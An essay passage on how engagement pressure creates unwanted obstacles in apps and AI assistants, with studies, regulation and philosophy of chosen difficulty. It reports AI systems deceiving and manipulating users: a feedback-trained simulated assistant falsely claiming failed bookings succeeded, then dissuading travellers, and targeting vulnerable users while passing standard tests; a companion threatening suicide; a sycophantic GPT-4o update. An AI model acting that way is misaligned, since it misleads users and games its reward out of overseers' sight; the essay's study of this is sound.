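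Problems can be worse in longer relationships. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been romantically involved with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The interviews show that this behavior occurs but not how often, because the researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their experiences.

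*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest. It is unclear whether romance prolongs conversations or whether people who already intend to talk for a long time are more inclined to romance.

### What a model learns from its users' reactions

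The clearest demonstration that training can produce obstacles nobody designed comes from a simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a small, already safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit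 New York in such weather.

This is a clear example of an imposed obstacle. The user wants a ticket, but the assistant raises doubts about the trip because users who give up on travelling don't find out that the tool is broken. No developer asked for this behaviour, and the filter meant to prevent bad behaviour encouraged it.

In another setting, simulated users wanted approval for something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Only 2 percent of them rewarded the assistant for encouragement, yet it learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. To see why so few are enough, suppose 98 users out of 100 reward good advice and 2 reward encouragement. An assistant that treats everyone alike does best with good advice, which earns 98 rewards. But if it can tell the two groups apart from what they write, it can earn all 100 by giving each group the response it rewards.

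This also makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent of such users scored the same as before. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved some models' test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The experiment shows that the loop behind the withheld recipe can work, at least with these models and with simulated users' ratings as the reward. It doesn't show what a model would learn if its developers rewarded it for longer conversations. The simulated users may also be cruder than real ones, and training covered conversations of only one or two exchanges because attempts with up to ten were unstable.

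Something similar has happened in a real product, with flattery instead of obstacles. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become far too agreeable. In an account published that May, OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that the company's usual evaluations and small user trials had not revealed a problem. Some experts had been uneasy about the model's style, but OpenAI released the update because the test results were good, a decision it later called a mistake.

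The closest thing to the withheld recipe appeared in ChatGPT about a year later. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that OpenAI updated its GPT-5.3 model in mid-March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". The release notes gave examples such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". LLM Reference's *GPT-5.3 Instant* dates the change to 16 March and attributes it to user feedback. OpenAI therefore treated the habit as a fault. Neither account explains how the model picked it up. Training on people's reactions could have caused it, as could the large amount of advertising copy and clickbait in the text that models learn from.

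Such a phrase becomes an obstacle when the assistant withholds part of what the user asked for. A user who already has the whole recipe can ignore an offer to suggest a dish, and may be glad of it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in assistants, includes "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once" in its list of engagement hooks. The same list covers phrases such as "I'm always here for you", which may foster dependence but don't withhold anything. A high score on the whole list would therefore be weak evidence that an assistant creates obstacles.

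Complaints have continued since the update. A user on OpenAI's forum writes in *Serious Report* that many replies from a later model, GPT-5.6, end with two or three suggestions for what to do next. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines chatbots as a source of mental health support, one interviewee says they told a chatbot to stop asking questions and it still had the last word.

In a TikTok trend that had spread widely by early October 2026, people told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posted its replies. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes farewells built from what the chatbot remembered about the user, including dates, events and small shared habits. Such messages may make it harder to leave, but people asked for them as a joke and presumably posted the most affecting ones.

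The evidence is therefore stronger for some obstacles than for others. Researchers have documented designed obstacles, such as levels and hidden cancellation, in products on sale. They have also found farewells that delay people in such products, though they don't know where these come from. They have documented learned obstacles in simulations. The claim that a deployed chatbot has learned from engagement data to hold back answers is still a prediction, though a reasonable one. A company with the training records could check it by comparing how often its model withholds information before and after training on usage data.

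### When values change and nobody manipulates

Engagement can also change what people care about, and some philosophers think such a change can be wrong even without manipulation. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman and colleagues argue that talking with AI systems can change a person's values without her noticing, and that this can alienate her from her identity. They add that language models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, so people elsewhere have more to lose. Aboodi replies that such a shift may be a problem if it results from manipulation, but isn't a separate problem. He also argues that worrying about authenticity and autonomy is itself peculiar to WEIRD cultures.

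Suppose a woman in Manila talks to an assistant about her work most evenings for two years. The assistant never lies to her or pressures her, but it gives advice as if people naturally move away for better jobs. Without noticing, she slowly comes to care less about living near her parents. On Aboodi's view, nothing has gone wrong unless the assistant manipulated her. New colleagues might have had the same effect, and she probably wouldn't have noticed that either.

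A defender of Buijsman and colleagues could suggest telling her how her values changed and seeing whether she accepts it. If she is appalled, she has a reason to reconsider them. But people are sometimes appalled to discover where good values came from, and learning that she got hers from a chatbot doesn't show that they are bad for her.

The dispute depends a good deal on what counts as manipulation. If manipulation requires intent, the assistant that talked people out of their flights may have manipulated nobody, since its developers didn't intend to manipulate and the model probably didn't either. Yet those users seem to have grounds for complaint. Rauh and colleagues define dark patterns without reference to the designer's intent, and a similar definition of manipulation would cover this case. Aboodi could then condemn the most troubling cases of learned influence without treating inauthenticity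 as a separate wrong, and the remaining cases would closely resemble the ordinary influence of friends and colleagues.

That seems to favour Aboodi on the first point, but the woman in Manila may still have a complaint. The assistant gives millions of people the same slant, which suits some of their lives much better than others. This is Nguyen's tailoring argument again, and it would apply even if the woman had noticed the change and welcomed it. The argument also weakens the second objection, since a family that has never thought in terms of authenticity can still mind that its children are taking up foreign ideas about what they owe their parents.

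### What the law covers

The law is clearest about designed obstacles, particularly those that stop people cancelling. Chen and Hiniker describe a permanent order that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained against the dating company Match Group, which had used messages such as "someone likes you" to draw people back. The order restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. A federal appeals court struck down a general "click to cancel" rule in July 2025 because the FTC, which must now bring cases under older laws, had skipped a required step in making it.

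Cases about social media design are harder, because endless scrolling and autoplay don't prevent anyone from leaving. Dozens of US states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had built features to keep young people using Facebook and Instagram compulsively. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child.

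In the European Union, the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' wellbeing. In February 2026, the European Commission relied on this second duty when it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, broke the law. But the Act's rule on interfaces covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it may not apply to private conversations with a chatbot.

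Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems, including chatbots, that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, whether or not they were designed to do so. De Freitas and colleagues think manipulative farewells fit this description. But the ban applies only if a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and a teaser that keeps someone for 80 seconds would hardly qualify by itself. A regulator would have to show that repeated exposure does significant harm, for example to a lonely person who hears such a teaser every night.

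New York and California have rules for companion chatbots. New York's rules, in force since November 2025, require operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, impose similar duties, require reminders for minors to take a break, and let people sue over violations. An early version of the California bill would also have required operators to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or otherwise encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

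## Telling wanted difficulty from unwanted

Regulators can act against a six-screen cancellation page because hardly anyone wants one. They couldn't ban difficulty in general, since people pay for crosswords and enter marathons. A system meant to serve someone therefore has to work out which obstacles that person wants to keep, and it can go wrong in two ways.

| | The obstacle stays, or the system adds it | The system removes it |
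|---|---|---|
| Chosen obstacle | The runner climbs the hill she likes | Error: an assistant drives a marathon runner to the finish |
| Imposed obstacle | Error: an app locks a comparison it could show at once | The app shows the comparison |

A system that maximises engagement tends to add difficulty nobody wanted, like the lock, while a helper that only completes goals tends to remove difficulty that people wanted. The marathon runner told the helper she wanted to reach the finish line, and a car would get her there fastest, but she meant to run there. In Suits's terms, the helper has recorded her pre-lusory goal but missed her lusory attitude.

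One company can make both errors for the same reason. A student who gets finished answers from a homework assistant learns less from each exercise, so she is more likely to need the assistant for the next one and uses it more, even though nothing has slowed her down.

### Devotion and compulsion look alike

Suppose two people play the same word game for two hours every night. One loves it, and the other wishes he could stop. The company guesses that 70 percent of its heaviest players are like the first and 30 percent are like the second. If both kinds are equally likely to play every night, the odds for any one player stay at 70 to 30 after a year of perfect attendance, and after two.

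Other behaviour helps a little. Someone who deletes the game and reinstalls it a week later may be struggling to quit, but novelists also abandon a book and go back to it. A player who pays to skip a five-day wait probably doesn't want it, but people also pay for help with difficulty they want, as when a climber hires a guide. To interpret such behaviour, the company needs to know what the person thinks of the obstacle, or what she would do if it were optional.

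### Four tests and the cases they get wrong

The obvious test of whether people want an obstacle is to offer a free way round it and see whether they take it. This gives the right answer for the gate and for most marathon runners, but the wrong one for a student who means to learn algebra and accepts the worked solution because she is tired.

People can also have good reason to give up a struggle they value. In *High Challenge* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a researcher who has spent twenty years working on a cure for cancer, gaining skills and friends, when an alien superintelligence offers one for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky thinks the researcher must take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of solving the problem. Accepting the cure shows that the result mattered more than the work, but the work may still have been one of the best things in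 the researcher's life.

Offering a skip to test whether players want a challenge can also spoil the challenge. Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* (2008) describes a computer game with a side corridor that bypasses every enemy, leads to the same rewards, and is always visible out of the corner of the player's eye. Yudkowsky suspects that the game would be less fun even for someone who never used the corridor. He offers no experiment, but one reader commented that *Skyrim*, which lets players lower the difficulty at any time, had much this effect. The reader found the harder settings more satisfying but felt tempted to turn them down after every difficult battle. A company could limit the damage by offering the skip only once, before play begins, or only to a small sample of players.

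Another test is to ask people afterwards whether the time was well spent. This works for someone who scrolls past midnight and regrets it, but not when an obstacle has changed the values by which the person judges it. Even the runners who ran injured to save a streak told Ingalls and colleagues that they didn't regret it. They may be right, but someone whose streak had captured her values would say the same. The answer also depends on when people are asked. A climber who has just fallen off a route for the fifth time may call the day a waste but still come back on Saturday.

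One proposed test of whether an obstacle is wanted is whether someone would choose it if she knew who profited from it. This isn't enough, because a gambler can know that the casino keeps a share of bets and still play while wishing he wouldn't. Knowing about the profit can also put people off something useful. For example, a language app might repeat old words because repetition helps memory, and show an advert after each exercise. A learner who finds out that the app earns money from the adverts might refuse the repetition too.

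Sometimes nobody profits from an obstacle. When the simulated assistant talked travellers out of their flights, for example, telling them that the booking tool was broken would have been more useful than naming a beneficiary. So instead of asking who profits, it is better to ask whether the person would accept the obstacle if she knew why it was there.

Another question is whether the person can change the obstacle or walk away from it. The runner can turn round halfway up her hill, but she can't unlock the page. The answer doesn't always separate wanted difficulty from unwanted, though. A solo sailor in the middle of the Atlantic can't leave, and may have gone there partly for that reason. People whose values have been captured by a step counter keep wearing it, even though they could take it off in a second.

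These tests fail in different cases, so it is worth running several. The runner's lock is a clear case. The runner would take a free way past it, would resent the reason for it, and can't change it. A designer who learned this would have little excuse for keeping the lock. Cases are harder when the results conflict, and many of these involve a person who wants different things at different times.

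### Which version of the person counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant, for the sake of her health, to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. This is self-binding, in which people set limits that they expect to resist. Later she tells the assistant to forget that and order her a burger. Obeying her would make the limit worthless, but refusing would mean overruling an adult about what she eats.

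In their model, a person's state of mind, written θ, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a system's actions can change it. The system tries to maximise a total of the form

Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where R_θ is the score that a person in state θ gives to the system's action *a* at time *t*, which takes the world from one state *s* to the next. Ordinary methods leave out θ, as if her standards never changed. Once they can change, someone has to decide which θ does the scoring.

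The choice matters for Bob, who will become a conspiracy theorist if a system shows him conspiracy content. At first he scores such content at −100, but once it has changed him, he scores it at +100 each time he sees more. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three rounds, so converting him raises its total. If the system counts only his verdict at the end, converting him raises its score even in a single round, because the changed Bob judges the whole episode. The flaw in asking people afterwards is that it rewards a system for changing them.

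Judging everything by the person's original standards would protect Bob but not Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike living as one. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose standards should count, and find a problem with each.

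| Whose standards count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The same, and her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system may block a genuine change of mind, or give her a life she comes to hate |
| Those she would have developed without the system | It can't help her develop better ones, and may still influence her badly |
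| The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | There may be almost nothing it is allowed to do |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | It may serve clickbait, which pleases her once and disappoints her later |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is |
| Every set she could come to have: none may rate the result worse than if the system did nothing | Often it may do nothing |

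The last rule is the most cautious. One of the men with ten hours for exercise walks for an hour, climbs for an hour and spends eight on the sofa. By his original standard, 2√s + 2√c, his week is worth 4. If a step device captured his values, he would count only the hours he walked and give the same week a 1. Five hours of each activity would be better by both standards (8.94 and 5), so the rule allows an assistant to encourage it. But ten hours of walking and no climbing would also be better by both (6.32 and 10), so the rule allows that too and gives the assistant no way to choose between them. For the man who already spends five hours on each, any change would make his week worse by his original standard, so the rule permits none.

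Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

Alice's friends would probably ask her why she had changed her mind, and an assistant could too. It could also agree on terms with her when she sets the limit, such as letting her lift it whenever she likes but having the change take effect the next day. A craving will usually have passed by then, but she will still want the change if she made a considered decision, perhaps after good news from her doctor. The delay should apply only to limits she has asked for, since a company could otherwise use it to hold up cancellations. It won't help someone whose values a score captured years ago, because he will confirm his choice tomorrow and again next month. A record of why he used to climb would be more useful to him.

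Someone who chooses a difficulty may regret it once their life is in danger. The blogger Scott Alexander raises such a case in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on a world where technology has solved every practical problem. For some climbers, Everest wouldn't count without a real risk of death, so Bostrom mentions zones where the rescue machines don't operate. Alexander asks what should happen when a climber falls into a crevasse in such a zone and shouts that she regrets her choice. He suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, then wonders whether the law should allow zones without one.

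The harm each possible mistake would do is a better guide here than any theory of which climber is the real one. If the machines wrongly rescue her, she loses one ascent and can try again, but if they wrongly leave her, she dies and has no later preferences to respect. Alice's burger is much harder to decide, because neither mistake does much harm on a single evening.

### One signal to interpret the rest

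A company with millions of users can't ask each of them about each obstacle, so it needs some way to interpret their behavior. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) propose finding one action whose meaning is fairly certain, which they call an anchor, and using it to interpret the others. They tried this on Twitter's notifications about tweets. Their anchor was clicking "See less often" on a notification, which they assumed nobody does to a notification they value.

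Here is a simplified version of the reasoning, with invented figures. Suppose users value half of all notifications and click "See less often" on 2 percent of the total. All those clicks fall on the unwanted half, so users click on 4 percent of unwanted notifications. Suppose they also click on 3 percent of the notifications they have opened. Since 3 percent is three quarters of 4 percent, this seems to imply that users don't want 75 percent of what they open.

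It would be odd if opening a notification were a sign that the user didn't want it. That reading overlooks that people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, so they are more likely to complain about an unwanted one after opening it. If they complain about 8 percent of the unwanted notifications they open, then the 3 percent complaint rate means that 37.5 percent of opened notifications are unwanted and users value the other 62.5 percent. In that case, opening a notification is a mildly good sign that the user wanted it.

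Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. When their model ignored the link between opening a notification and complaining about it, a click on a notification implied only a 32 percent chance that the user valued it, below the 50 percent they had initially assumed. With the link included, the figure was 65 percent. Watching a video implied a 77 percent chance, and replying 93 percent. A long session on Twitter was strong evidence of value if the user had entered the app by opening the notification on her phone's home screen (91 percent), but weak evidence if she was already using the app (64 percent).

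To estimate how people treat notifications they don't value, Milli and colleagues used a set that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that users valued none of them. Some people must have liked some of those. The model also gives a 95 percent chance that a user values a tweet if they linger on it for more than 12 seconds. That figure deserves suspicion, because a person scrolling on impulse lingers too, and may seldom file a complaint. The researchers checked their measure by looking at whether its inferences seemed sensible. They refused to judge it by engagement, since they had built it to differ from engagement. They left it to later work to compare the measure with surveys or to test whether fewer users complained and quit.

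A game company could apply the same method to obstacles by putting a "fewer waits like this" button on its gates and a similar one on its hard levels, then learning which other behaviours accompany pressing them. It would have to add the buttons first, and Milli and colleagues stress that no analysis can recover what users value if clicks are the only way a platform lets them express it. Even a good anchor would miss captured users, because someone who has come to care most about the leaderboard won't ask to see less of it.

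### Help that removes the practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), describes a school trial that provides the best-known evidence on removing useful difficulty. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some students practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* compares the results of the two AI groups with those of the students who had no AI.

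| Chatbot during practice | Practice problems solved | Test afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Hints only | 127% more | No difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both chatbots were teaching mathematics. An early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The other chatbot gave hints, which prevented the harm to learning, but students who used it learned no more than those who worked alone, despite solving more than twice as many problems in practice.

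More recent experiments tested whether help also makes people give up sooner. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans online to solve problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three final problems to work on alone. They could skip any problem without penalty, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

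| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved: AI group, others | Final problems skipped: AI group, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with an assistant could reach 3 by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened people with a test before the practice, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could easily have been due to chance, although it reappeared in the reading experiment.

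The lower scores are therefore better established than the loss of persistence. They also have a simple explanation, since people who copy answers get less practice. Skipping is harder to interpret, because someone with nothing at stake who has just watched a machine do fractions in a second may reasonably decide that three more aren't worth doing. Liu and colleagues tested people right after about ten minutes of help, so their study doesn't show whether the effect lasts a day or builds up over a year.

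Both studies show that the difficulty was useful, but not that anyone wanted it. Fraction exercises are usually someone else's idea. A pupil who wants to understand mathematics still chooses the difficulty, but one who only wants to go home does not, even though his teacher set the exercises for his benefit. Schools have some authority to insist on such exercises, but a general-purpose assistant doesn't get that authority just because practice is good for people. If a plumber wants help with an invoice, for example, the assistant should write it.

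The simplest way to tell whether people want difficulty is to ask them how much help they want, and the second experiment suggests that the timing of the question matters. Afterwards, 61 percent of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27 percent had used it for hints or clarification, and 12 percent hadn't used it. The answer-seekers solved 65 percent of the final problems. The hint-seekers solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had never had an assistant. The two groups had done similarly well at the start, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hint-seekers may have cared more. Still, most people seem to take a complete answer when one word will always get it, perhaps including some who had hoped to learn.

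An assistant could instead ask at the start of a project whether the person wants the finished thing or the ability to make it. Someone with a leaking tap and guests on the way wants the tap fixed, while someone who has just bought an old house may want to learn plumbing. The new homeowner could ask for hints only, with a day's delay before any change to that setting takes effect. After that, the assistant should mostly avoid mentioning the easier path, because a reminder in every reply would keep it in view, like Yudkowsky's corridor.

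Liu and colleagues are sceptical of this kind of remedy. They call user-facing measures such as Socratic tutors "band-aids" because users are still tempted to hand over the work, though the team didn't test any such measures. Yudkowsky writes in *Devil's Offers* that when he was young he thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. He has since changed his mind, and says he adopted the belief because it was easy to market. But if a system withholds some options, someone has to decide which. When a reader of *Harmful Options* asked whom people would trust to do that, another replied that they might at least trust themselves. A setting that users choose in advance leaves the decision to them.

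### Challenge when machines could do everything

All this assumes that people will still want difficulty when they no longer need it. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a utopia where nobody is ill and everyone has all the goods and company they could want. He argues that people there would play games, because they would have nothing left that they needed to do.

More capable machines don't abolish games, because players can forbid whatever the machines make possible. A marathon already forbids taxis, and it could forbid anything faster that someone invents. Mitchell makes a similar point in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* about runners who stay off the infield. If they were allowed to cut across it, the race would be different and shorter, but it would still need rules against riding a bicycle or setting bear traps for other runners.

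It is harder to say why anyone should take on the difficulty of a game. Hurka argues in *Games and the good* (2006) that a game's goal is trivial, so the game's value lies entirely in the process. Yorke, in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, finds another answer in Suits, who treats exercising the abilities that games call on as good in itself. On either view, it doesn't matter that a machine could do the thing better, because its success isn't an exercise of the player's abilities.

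Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion in *High Challenge* by imagining a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. The games are hard, so programs help the players. Making games hard and then writing software to make them easy seems wasteful, and the logical end is a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever. He concludes that a good life needs goals that are good to pursue as well as to reach. In a race, it matters to him that the runner could lose and that she relies on her own skill and willpower. This view doesn't extend to the cancer cure. When other people are suffering, the result comes first, and an assistant that let them suffer longer to preserve a scientist's enjoyable struggle would have its priorities wrong.

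In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which no human effort serves any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's review (2024), also titled *Deep Utopia*, even exercise and study would be unnecessary, because tiny machines could train people's bodies while they slept and AI could write knowledge into their brains. Bostrom suggests that AI could then design engaging tasks for people, which he calls artificial purpose. The AI would need to know which challenges people want. If it learned this from the hours they spent on them, it would be an engagement maximiser with unlimited resources.

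One objection is that such lives would lack meaning. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody in Bostrom's utopia could do. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that isn't enough. Suits was also uneasy about his own utopia. His Grasshopper worries that people who learned they were only playing would think their lives worthless. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes Suits as leaving readers with a choice between delusion and oblivion.

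This is a serious objection to the claim that games could replace everything else people do, but a much weaker one to the claim that chosen challenge would still matter. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet millions of people still play. Few of them seem to think they are producing anything of value, or to need that belief to enjoy the game.

Alexander worries instead that complete knowledge would ruin sport. If a weightlifter could work out from her genes and training plan exactly what she would be able to lift in two years, he doesn't think the contest would be very exciting. He is probably right about the contest. But many people in a city marathon can predict their finishing time to within a few minutes, and know that thousands of others will finish ahead of them. They run anyway, because knowing their time in advance is no substitute for running the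 course.
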